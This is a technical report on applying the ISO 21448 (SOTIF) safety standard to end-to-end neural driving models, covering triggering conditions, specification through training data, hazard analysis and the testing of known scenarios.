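# Applying ISO 21448 (SOTIF) verification and validation to end-to-end driving models

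## What SOTIF covers and what an end-to-end driving model is

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), is an international standard for driver-assistance and automated-driving functions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in June 2022 and now lists it for revision. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what the developers specified, or limits on what the system can do, that can contribute to dangerous driving. A different standard covers faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed program.

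An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or a control command. The older, modular design uses separately specified elements for sensing, planning and actuation (steering, braking and accelerating). Much of ISO 21448 follows the modular design. It describes a driving function as a sequence of sensing, planning and acting, and has separate tests for sensing and planning. In an end-to-end model one network does both, so anyone applying the standard has to work out what each of its steps can still establish.

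### Dangerous without a fault

A camera can work exactly as designed and still produce a washed-out image when it points into a low sun. ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety, does not cover that case because it deals with malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, and it addresses faults that make the car deviate from that functionality.

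ISO 21448 is for functions where that assumption may be wrong. ISO's examples are a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, one that copes badly with variations in sensor input, and a decision-making algorithm that behaves in ways people do not expect. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly where a system uses machine learning, and it places the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within ISO 21448. (ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, now sits beside it.)

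The boundary between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is usually clear, but some cases involve both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts problems in outward-facing sensors by root cause. A light detector that loses sensitivity is a random hardware failure and a firmware crash is a systematic fault, so both fall mainly under ISO 26262. Haze that scatters light, or dirt on a radar's cover, exposes a performance limit of a sensor that still works, so these fall under SOTIF. A crack in a lens can let in moisture that condenses on the glass, and this combination falls partly under each standard. Calibration that drifts with age can fall under either, depending on how the safety team analyzes it.

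ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, meaning a mistake present in every copy of a product. There is a separate standard because the remedies differ. This distinction applies well to a trained network. If the network brakes late in glare, every copy will do the same, but there may be no faulty line of code to find and correct.

One weakness of SOTIF is that ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) concludes that SOTIF therefore concerns only the safety of the specification, even though society's demands, the engineers' intention and the written specification can all differ. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the related criticism that the standard allows for an iterative, experimental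 search for hazards but assumes developers can reach a complete enough specification before they deploy the car. Both objections apply more strongly to a network that learns from recorded driving, because nobody writes down most of what it learns.

ISO 21448 applies to emergency systems such as automatic braking and to automation levels 1 to 5, which range from simple driver assistance to a car that can drive itself anywhere. It covers misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, but not cyberattacks or eye injuries from a lidar beam. It also excludes airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

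### From low sun to an injured pedestrian

Suppose an end-to-end driving model is driving a car down a residential street at 40 km/h late in the afternoon, with the sun low and straight ahead. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the model slows the car too late. At that speed, a half-second delay in braking adds more than five metres to the stopping distance. The camera, the computer and the brakes all work as built.

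ISO 21448 breaks such an event into a causal chain. It begins with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. Here the low sun is one, and the van that hides the pedestrian until the last moment is probably another; the standard allows for several conditions that build up gradually. An insufficiency does no harm without its trigger. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system becomes dangerous when a slower vehicle is ahead in the same lane on a curve, and otherwise works as intended.

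The functional insufficiency can take two forms, and either could have caused the late braking. It may be a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as poor recognition of people against glare. Or it may be an insufficiency of specification, such as the lack of a requirement to slow down beside a van that hides the pavement. The two need different remedies, because a better camera would not correct a missing requirement.

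When an insufficiency in one element of the system is triggered, that element produces an inadequate output, called an output insufficiency. In a modular car, this might be a camera-based pedestrian detector registering a person half a second late. ISO 21448 distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point one, which does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If a radar detects the pedestrian in time and the planner uses that detection, the camera's delay need not cause hazardous behaviour.

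Hazardous behaviour is the next link, and the first visible from outside the car. In the example, the car brakes too late. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. Their own worked example, in which ice plates lie on the roof of a truck ahead, includes two functional insufficiencies that can lead to the same injury. The first is in sensing. The automated car can observe the truck's load only to a limited extent, so it fails to adjust its distance, which is the hazardous behaviour. The second is in planning. When the ice falls, the car carries out a badly specified evasive manoeuvre and endangers a vehicle in the next lane.

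The behaviour can lead to a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and the hazard can lead to harm, which in this standard means injury to people, not damage to property. A car approaching a crossing point too fast to stop is a hazard even when the road is empty. It leads to harm only in a scenario where someone is in the way, and only if nobody brings the situation under control. At level 2, where a human must supervise, an alert driver might brake in time, but one looking at a phone would not. ISO classes such inattention as indirect misuse because it makes the outcome worse without causing the car's behaviour.

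By stepping out from behind the van, the pedestrian both helps to trigger the insufficiency and enters the car's path. A team that multiplied the probability of the trigger by the probability of someone being in the way, as if the two were independent, would understate the risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that the standard requires developers to account for this dependence if they use exposure to a scenario to argue that the risk is lower.

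Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines hazardous behaviour, although it defines hazards, triggering conditions and insufficiencies by reference to it. Defining the term by its causes or consequences would therefore be circular. They instead start from the general meaning of hazard, a potential source of harm, and define hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. The rest of this report uses their definition.

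### Four areas of scenarios and nine clauses

The standard sorts every scenario relevant to a function's use by whether the developers know of it and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The scenario of the street with the van at low sun is in area 3 before anyone has tested it. The first test that reveals the late braking moves it to area 2, and a change to the car that fixes the problem moves it to area 1. People sometimes misapply these labels. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that lays out scenes in a simulator, finds those where the navigation software violates a safety boundary, and flags them as area 3. Strictly speaking, a scenario leaves area 3 once the tool flags it.

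*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, describes the goal as shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios and holds that having fewer of them means lower risk. However, Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. Finding and fixing a thousand very rare scenarios could therefore reduce risk less than fixing one that occurs every sunny evening.

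The sorting also requires deciding what counts as one scenario. If the car passes a test with a white van, a developer would like to conclude that it would also pass with a grey one ten minutes later. In a modular system, an engineer who has traced late braking to weak contrast in the detector has a reason to group scenes by contrast. Grouping them this way for an end-to-end model requires some evidence of what determined the network's output. That evidence is hard to get, which accounts for much of the difficulty in arguing from tested scenarios to untested ones.

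ISO 21448 sets out the SOTIF activities in clauses 5 to 13. The clause titles below are shortened from ISO's, and the descriptions draw on the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

| Clause | Subject | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specification and design | Describe the function, its design and its known limits |
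| 6 | Hazards | Identify hazardous behaviours, evaluate their risk and set acceptance criteria |
| 7 | Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Search for weaknesses and for the conditions that activate them |
| 8 | Functional modifications | Improve the system or restrict its use, then return to clause 5 |
| 9 | Verification and validation strategy | Choose test methods and set validation targets |
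| 10 | Known scenarios | Test the elements and the whole system in scenarios already identified |
| 11 | Unknown scenarios | Show that the risk from hazardous scenarios not yet found is low enough |
| 12 | Achievement of SOTIF | Review the evidence, make the argument and recommend for or against release |
| 13 | Operation phase | Monitor cars in the field and deal with what comes to light |

In these clauses, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that counts as not unreasonable, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. A validation target is the measurable value that a developer uses to argue that the criterion is met, such as a given number of hours in an endurance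 run without hazardous behaviour.

As Betschinske and colleagues describe clause 6, a hazardous behaviour is not considered further if every hazard it can cause is either controllable in general or harmless. Late braking in front of a pedestrian is neither, so it remains in the process. Beyond this filter, the standard leaves developers a good deal of freedom. Putze and colleagues found that it has few outright requirements compared with ISO 26262 or the aerospace standards, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require anyone to quantify risk.

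Engineers use "verification" and "validation" loosely, so both terms need defining. FAME's *Verification* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, defines verification in general use as proving that a system meets all its specifications at some stage of development. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes safety validation in ISO 26262 as the assurance that the safety goals are sufficient and that the design has achieved them. In machine learning, by contrast, a validation set is data that engineers hold back from training to compare versions of a network.

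In this report, verification means showing that the system behaves acceptably in known hazardous scenarios (clause 10), and validation means showing that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low (clause 11). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) divided the work the same way in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which presents a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) for a pedestrian-braking system in a simulator. ISO's draft for comment, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), linked the clauses to the areas explicitly, with area 2 in the title of clause 10 and area 3 in that of clause 11. The published edition dropped the area numbers and defines validation more broadly, to cover confidence, gained through any examination or test, that the acceptance criteria will be met. The division is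 therefore a convenience, but it is useful for a network because its behaviour in tested scenes may be a poor guide to its behaviour in others.

### Three kinds of end-to-end driving model

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey covering work up to June 2026, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that the term "end-to-end" is now used in several senses. They count a system as end-to-end if its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to driving outputs for the final driving task, however much internal structure it has. That structure matters for a safety argument because it determines what an engineer can inspect between the camera input and the driving output.

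The simplest kind is direct control, and its standard example is now mostly of historical interest. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network at NVIDIA that takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs a steering command. The paper calls the system DAVE-2, but it is better known as PilotNet, the name used in a follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017). The output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r becomes infinite on a straight road while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. The network is tiny by later standards, with about 250,000 adjustable parameters and nine layers: one normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features, and three fully connected layers produce the steering value.

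For training data the NVIDIA team had collected about 72 hours of human driving by March 2016, some of it with the sun low enough to throw glare off the road and the windscreen. For N images the training process adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{c}_i-c_i\right)^2,$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the network's steering command for image i and $c_i$ is the human driver's. Good driving alone is poor teaching material for recovery, because a human rarely drifts out of the lane. The team therefore added shifted and rotated images, made with the help of two side cameras, and labelled each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. They also raised the share of curves, to counter a bias towards driving straight. An average over frames gives rare situations little weight unless someone intervenes in this way, and a pedestrian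 emerging from behind a van is far rarer than a bend.

Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a closed loop, where the model's own actions change what it receives next. A simulator shifted recorded video to match the network's steering. On a typical road trip in New Jersey, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. This figure measures how often a human took over, not what would have happened otherwise. The team designed the network's last three layers as a controller, but because they trained all the layers together, they could not cleanly separate the part that extracts features from the part that steers.

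Jointly trained networks with readable intermediate outputs restore some of that division. The best-known is UniAD, from 2023, which takes camera images as input. *GraphAD* (2024) lists its tasks as tracking surrounding objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), each module passes on "task queries", which are vectors of learned numbers, and a planner at the end combines the information in them into waypoints for the car to follow. Training uses labels for the intermediate tasks as well as recorded driving, and the error in the final plan can change the earlier modules. The tests of UniAD were open-loop, meaning that the recording plays on regardless of what the network plans, so a late decision never changes the next image.

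An engineer can check whether UniAD's tracked objects include the pedestrian, which is impossible with PilotNet. However, queries connect UniAD's modules, and the boxes and maps are read out from those queries. A correct box around the pedestrian therefore shows that the information was present at that point in the network, but not how much it influenced the waypoints.

The most recent kind of end-to-end driving model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images, often with an instruction in words, and produces both text and a planned path. Developers typically start from a large model already trained on images and language, then train it further on driving. Besides recorded human driving, Guan and colleagues list question-and-answer text about scenes and the preferences of human raters among the training signals used in the field. Some VLAs produce the path as tokens, the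 units in which a language model writes. In others, according to *MOJITO* (2026), the language part passes compressed internal vectors to a separate planner, and information flows only one way. A sentence about a pedestrian and the path past that pedestrian can then come from different parts of the system, so separate evidence is needed to show that the sentence is a faithful explanation, one that names what actually determined the decision.

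Researchers have begun to write SOTIF entries for this kind of model too. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how a driving VLA behaves as noise in the sensor data increases. A single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on how often noise causes severe changes in behaviour, and ties both to clauses of ISO 21448.

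It is hard to tell from this research which of these kinds of model run in customers' cars in 2026. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems when there was too little technical detail to compare them. A paper on UniAD cannot serve as the description of the network in a production car's safety case, and an outsider without the developer's documents may not even know whether the car has intermediate outputs to inspect.

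In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the kind of model determines how much of the causal chain can be inspected. PilotNet does not fit this example because it steers but cannot brake. The model must plan speed as well as direction, for example by outputting waypoints at fixed time steps, which get closer together as the car slows. If a single network turns images into a path, it is the only element between the camera and the controls, and its output insufficiency is the late-braking path. Any insufficiency in the network is then single-point unless a separate component corrects the path before the car follows it. UniAD's object list or a VLA's sentence may hint at what went wrong earlier, at the stage where a modular car would have a detector with its own specification and test.

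## Specifying safe behaviour and finding what triggers failure

Clauses 5 to 7 of ISO 21448 cover specifying the system, rating its hazards and searching for their causes, which a developer does before deciding what to test. Developers rate hazards for the whole car, so that step changes little when one network does the driving. Specification and the search for causes change much more, because both normally rely on separate elements with their own requirements and outputs.

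### Clause 5: what the car should do

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lists the ODD, the use cases, the driving policy and the system design as the main contents of a clause 5 specification. A use case can state the desired behaviour, limits such as a maximum speed, and assumptions about the surroundings and the people involved. ISO defines the driving policy as the strategy and rules that determine which actions are acceptable at the vehicle level.

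A driving policy can be precise enough to calculate with. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give one for a car approaching a stationary vehicle. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, the other vehicle is at distance $d$, and the car should stop with a gap $\Delta$ between them, the braking it needs is

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(d-\Delta)}.$$

The car starts to brake when $a$ reaches a comfortable 1 m/s², then follows the formula up to a limit of 8 m/s². With a gap of 5 m and a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), it begins braking 117.5 m away.

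In a modular car, the system design divides this job among the elements. The detector needs enough range to see the other vehicle in time, and the planner has to apply the formula. The developer of an end-to-end driving model can write down the same driving policy, because it describes the behaviour of the whole car. But no element is assigned to compute $d$, and nobody programs the rule. The network learns its behaviour in training, and the developer uses the formula to judge its output.

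*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as presupposing exhaustive, well-defined requirements. This is slightly too strong for ISO 21448, which includes an incomplete specification among the things to look for, but it fairly describes what an engineer needs to analyze a single element.

### Demonstrations and rewards as a specification

According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), a network gets its intended properties implicitly from the data and the training process, including the choice of architecture. The paper calls the lack of an explicit specification a virtue because it makes networks suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that the dataset must therefore count as part of the specification, and notes that data may sometimes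 be the only way to specify a function.

Training a model on human driving by minimising squared error pushes it towards the average of what drivers did in scenes it cannot tell apart. If nine out of ten recorded drivers passed a parked van at 40 km/h and the tenth slowed to 25 km/h, the model would learn to pass at 38.5 km/h, a speed that no driver chose and no engineer specified. Other training methods can keep the two behaviours apart, but the recorded drivers still determine how often the model learns to produce each one.

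A reward function also specifies behaviour indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and the reward function scores the results. Suppose the network loses one point for every second of delay and 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian, and that slowing down beside a van adds two seconds. Slowing down then raises the expected score only if it reduces the probability of a collision by more than 2 in 1,000. The developer has in effect specified that the car need not slow down for a smaller reduction in risk, and no safety engineer would approve that as a written requirement. What the network learns also depends on how often pedestrians step out in the simulator, so the choice of training scenes is part of the specification.

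Salay and Czarnecki (2018) say in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. This is compatible with the white paper's position. The data help determine behaviour, as a specification should, but an engineer cannot look up the correct path for a scene the data do not contain.

In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners reported a lack of guidelines and processes for selecting training data. According to the study, developers train iteratively, discovering what data they need through experience and experiment, and an unclear design domain makes the data hard to specify. If the data are part of the specification, developers are still writing the specification while they train the network.

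This blurs ISO 21448's distinction between an insufficiency of specification and a performance insufficiency. In a modular car, the written requirements usually show which one applies. If the detector is required to detect a pedestrian at 30 m in low sun and cannot, that is a performance insufficiency. If nobody wrote a requirement for low sun, that is an insufficiency of specification.

Suppose an end-to-end model brakes late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in low sun. If the recordings contain no such scenes, the specification has a gap. If they contain plenty and the network failed to learn from them, its performance is insufficient. If the recorded drivers were also dazzled and braked late, the network has learned what the data specified, but the specification is wrong. The car's behaviour looks the same in all three cases. Retraining might help in each, but more recordings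 of dazzled drivers would only reinforce the late braking.

A good average score cannot separate these cases either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* warns that two implementations can perform equally well by their own training measures and still have completely different, non-obvious insufficiencies. ISO 21448 is least helpful on specification. *Risk Management Core* (2023) found that the standard has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for insufficiencies of specification.

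### Clause 6: dangerous behaviour of the whole car

To identify hazardous behaviours, engineers can take each intended behaviour and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For braking, the results include a car that stops braking too soon, brakes too hard or brakes too little. The engineers then rate the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation, and how well the people involved could control the situation.

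Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this for interruptions in braking during the approach from 15 m/s. They model the car's motion, inject interruptions, and calculate the worst collision that a given total time without braking could cause. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain).

| Total time without braking | Worst possible result | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
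| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | – |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | S1 | Up to 7.8 m/s |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | S2 | Up to 10.3 m/s |
| More than 3.57 s | S3 | Up to 15 m/s |

These are worst cases because the effect of an interruption depends on its timing. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, and so did a single 2.39-second interruption at the worst moment. The severity classes apply to belted front-seat occupants, so a team would need different impact speeds for pedestrians.

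Nothing in the table refers to a detector or a planner, so the analysis works just as well for an end-to-end model. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of analysis for automated driving in general. A team can assess hazards and set safety goals at the level of behaviour without deciding whether a hazardous event would be caused by a broken part, a weak sensor, a learned component or a gap in the specification.

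A low rating under ISO 26262 does not exempt a network from this work. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens if a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel misclassifies the road as a motorway. They rate severity and controllability at 2 on scales from 0 to 3, and exposure as low. ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management for this combination, but ISO 21448 still requires the team to assess the residual risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

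Clause 6 also calls for acceptance criteria. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that for level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a numerical criterion for the vehicle down into verifiable performance for each component, but does not clearly explain how. A single network largely avoids the need for this division, but it also leaves a team with no smaller component to verify separately.

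### Clause 7: the search for causes

Clause 7 covers insufficiencies and triggering conditions in separate subclauses, one for planning algorithms and one for sensors and actuators. Researchers have followed the same division. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) address perception in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, while *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* treats a trajectory planner as a separate element.

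The example of the pedestrian and the van shows why this division is useful. At 40 km/h, full braking at 8 m/s² stops a car in about 7.7 m, ignoring brake delay, and the half-second delay in detection adds 5.6 m. A rule to slow to 25 km/h beside a van that hides the pavement would shorten both distances.

| | At 40 km/h | At 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected at once | 7.7 m | 3.0 m |
| Pedestrian detected half a second late | 13.3 m | 6.5 m |

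In a modular car, an engineer can test sensing and planning separately. Comparing the detector's output with labelled images shows that it registers people late in low sun. Giving the planner a perfect list of visible objects shows that it still passes the van at 40 km/h. If the pedestrian appears 10 m ahead, correcting either weakness prevents the collision, so both are multiple-point insufficiencies. If the pedestrian appears 7 m ahead, slowing down prevents the collision even with the late detector, but a perfect detector does not prevent it at 40 km/h. The missing rule to slow down therefore matters more at short distances, and the engineer can add it before anyone improves the camera.

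With an end-to-end model, the engineer sees only that the car passes the van at 40 km/h and brakes late. The engineer can still write the rule about vans, check whether the car obeys it, and repeat the scene under an overcast sky. If the car then brakes in time, low sun is a triggering condition, but the test does not show why. Glare may have hidden the pedestrian from the network, or the network may have detected the pedestrian and responded late because dazzled drivers did so in the recordings. The model outputs no list of detected objects that would distinguish these explanations. A jointly trained network such as UniAD does output one, but the path may not depend on that list.

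Engineers can also use the information passed between elements to reason backwards from a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide their 15-second approach into 150 steps, one per camera frame. From the limit of 1.97 seconds, they conclude that braking interruptions in fewer than 19 steps cannot cause a collision. In their model, the planner stops braking exactly when the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports no obstacle. The tracker drops an object only after several consecutive missed detections, so it can make up for some of the detector's misses but never adds any. Fewer than 19 detector misses in 150 frames therefore cannot cause a collision either. The derivation assumes perfect measurement of speed and distance, and no reaction delay.

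The reasoning stops at the detector because the detector is a neural network. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider it typically infeasible to specify such a component precisely enough to deduce which images would cause a miss. They therefore treat the camera and detector together as a source of random errors, and estimate the probability of a dangerous run of misses by testing under different conditions. In an end-to-end model, the network's output is the planned path, so the reasoning stops there. The limit of 19 steps still applies, but to steps in which the planned path doesn't include the necessary braking.

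That makes the limit harder to test. A team can count a detector's misses by comparing its output on recorded images with what was on the road. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that planning has no such ground truth. A planned path with less braking than the human driver used may be a mistake or a reasonable alternative, and a team generally has to let the model keep driving to find out which.

Another approach is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a control loop and looks for control actions that would be unsafe if they were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary STPA treats an end-to-end model as one opaque controller, so it misses interactions inside the model and hazards from biased data or an unsuitable training objective. *UniSTPA* extends the analysis to the model's internal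 modules and to five stages of its life: gathering information, preparing data, training, verification and deployment.

In their study of a level 3 motorway function, an analysis of the system in operation alone would have missed most of the unsafe actions they list. One example is an incomplete design of training scenes, which biases the data before any car has driven. If the data are part of the specification, it makes sense to look for problems there. However, the method covers only models with recognisable internal modules, so it would not help with PilotNet. It also identifies only possible causes. To establish that a particular gap in the data made a network brake late, a team would still need an experiment, such as retraining the network with the gap filled and everything else unchanged.

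### Definitions that lead back to each other

Putze and colleagues criticise the standard for leaving hazardous behaviour undefined. This affects other terms, because ISO defines SOTIF through risk and hazards, and hazards through hazardous behaviour. Validation targets depend on acceptance criteria, which depend on risk. They conclude that SOTIF itself lacks a clear definition. They also found that the standard takes its notion of exposure from ISO 26262, where it refers to a "failure mode", although SOTIF is about systems in which nothing has failed.

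They repair the definitions by starting from harm and building the other terms on it in order: hazard, hazardous behaviour, then triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies. In the definition of exposure, they replace the failure mode with the hazardous behaviour under analysis. This approach suits an end-to-end model because a team can identify harm, hazards and hazardous behaviour without examining the car's internal workings.

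The definitions of a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition still refer to each other, which is a problem for a network. It matters little in a modular car, because an engineer can often establish the insufficiency independently. For example, a radar's data sheet gives its field of view, from which an engineer can work out that it is too narrow for a sharp bend. If an end-to-end model brakes late in low sun, the late braking may be the only evidence both that the model has an insufficiency and that low sun triggers it. Saying that the network "has an insufficiency in low sun" then only restates that it brakes late in low sun, and gives no grounds for predicting what it will do in the glare of headlights on a wet road.

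*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* avoids the problem by using behaviour alone. It counts a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if a safety measure $g$ of the system falls below zero at any time $t$ in the run:

$$g(\mathrm{AS}(t))<0 \quad\text{for some } t\in[0,T],$$

where $\mathrm{AS}$ is the autonomous system and $T$ is the end of the run. A team could apply this test to any driving model. But it makes the entire scenario the trigger, whereas ISO means a specific condition within it. The sun, the van, its colour and the pedestrian's coat are all in the scenario, and the test does not separate them.

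### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 includes some guidance on learned systems. According to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), section D.2 of Annex D is titled "Implications for Machine Learning". The whole annex, including its guidance on driving policy, is informative, so it adds no requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends that section. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI system, analyze its safety, and build the evidence for a safety case. A full clause covers data, including dataset requirements, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers can use it to write down and check much of what training data would otherwise specify only implicitly.

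The document also describes safety-related properties, which ISO selects from the broader AI vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, which includes robustness, reliability and explainability. A property is useful for testing when a team can turn it into a measurable requirement, which is easier for some properties than others. Abbaspour and colleagues do this for a component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. For robustness, they require a loss of less than 1% in accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 m. For reliability, they require at least 99% correct classification and no more than one false classification in ten hours. For fairness, they allow a difference of at most 2% between types of area and road conditions. They derive no requirement from explainability.

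The paper's illustrative numbers show that a component requirement can be far looser than the target for the vehicle. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, while the paper's example target is one undesired event per million kilometres. The vehicle would meet that target only if at most one in a thousand false classifications led to an undesired event, and the team would need separate evidence for that.

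ISO/PAS 8800 leaves important gaps for end-to-end models. ISO states that the document covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. It also leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 21448 and other vehicle-level standards. Nolte and colleagues point out that it requires traceability between vehicle requirements and AI requirements but gives no method for establishing it. A developer therefore has to decide how to turn a requirement such as "slow down beside a van that hides the pavement" into a requirement on the data or on the planned path.

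Nolte and colleagues think part of the difficulty comes from separating "AI" and "non-AI" safety problems too sharply. They argue that much of the uncertainty comes from the open world and would exist however engineers built the car. Their hypothetical example is close to the one here, with a pedestrian about to step out between parked vehicles. They trace the danger to a specification that omits hidden areas where pedestrians may be, a gap that would affect hand-written software as much as a neural network.

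Nolte and colleagues are right about much of clause 5 and nearly all of clause 6, where a team that treats the network as a special case may neglect ordinary work on use cases and hazards. Their argument is weaker for clause 7. They themselves accept that learned models are too opaque for the structural assessment that engineers apply to other elements, and that questions about datasets are specific to AI.

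For a car that uses machine learning to perceive and decide, their remedy for the example is to turn the missing specification into a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. A jointly trained network with an intermediate map can learn from these labels, but a network that learns only from recorded paths has no output the labels apply to. It would need recordings of drivers who slow down beside parked vans.

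## Testing known scenarios when sensing and planning are one network

Clause 10 covers testing the car in scenarios that contain the triggering conditions a team has identified, such as low sun beside a parked van. Its main parts deal with sensing, the planning algorithm, actuation, the integrated system and the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. An end-to-end driving model changes the actuation tests little, but it makes the sensing and planning tests much harder to run separately, so tests of the whole car have to supply most of the evidence.

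### The five parts of clause 10

ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 predecessor of the standard, lists test methods for the first four parts. The lists include types of test but no thresholds, so developers have to set their own pass criteria. The 2022 edition has the same four headings, slightly reworded, and adds one for the fifth part.

| Part | Example of a pass in a modular car | Direct control (PilotNet) | Readable intermediate outputs (UniAD) | Driving VLA |
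|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The detector registers the pedestrian early enough | Sensor hardware only | Hardware, boxes and maps | Hardware and answers to questions |
| Planning algorithm | The planner brakes in time, given a correct list of objects | Not possible separately | Not possible with a hand-written list | Only for inputs in words |
| Actuation | The brakes and steering follow commands | Possible | Possible | Possible |
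| Integrated system | The car stops with a safe gap | Possible, for steering | Possible | Possible |
| Residual risk | The known scenarios together add little enough risk | Possible, for steering | Possible | Possible |

The 2019 methods for sensing include measuring a sensor's range and resolution, testing it in damp, cold and poor light, and ageing it artificially. These hardware tests don't depend on the driving network, because the camera is a separate part in any car, but tests of how the software interprets the image do. In a modular car, a team can require the detector to register a pedestrian at 30 m in low sun, with a stated probability of failure. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) notes that a team can check most of such a requirement in an open-loop test on recordings, because the requirement doesn't depend on what the car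 does next. The team can collect the recordings before the other components exist and still use them after those components change. A team cannot run this test on PilotNet because it outputs only a steering command.

Planning tests check that the algorithm reacts when it should and doesn't intervene otherwise. Testing the planner with a perfect list of objects doesn't work for UniAD, because nobody can write by hand the learned vector for a perfectly perceived pedestrian. A team could describe a pedestrian to a driving VLA in words, but would then have to decide how the model should respond when the images show an empty road.

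Some research models take part of their input in human-readable form. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes editing such inputs one at a time. Changing the colour of a traffic light readily changed the car's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the car's speed with a fixed value, the car still avoided obstacles. These are useful planning tests, but they cover only the inputs a person can read and edit.

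Actuation tests measure how closely the brakes and steering follow commands at different temperatures and loads, and as the parts age. *A Formal-Methods Approach* notes that a team must test in closed loop how well the car tracks a requested acceleration, but can do so independently of the other components. A model that outputs a path also needs a controller to turn the path into commands, and that controller needs its own tests.

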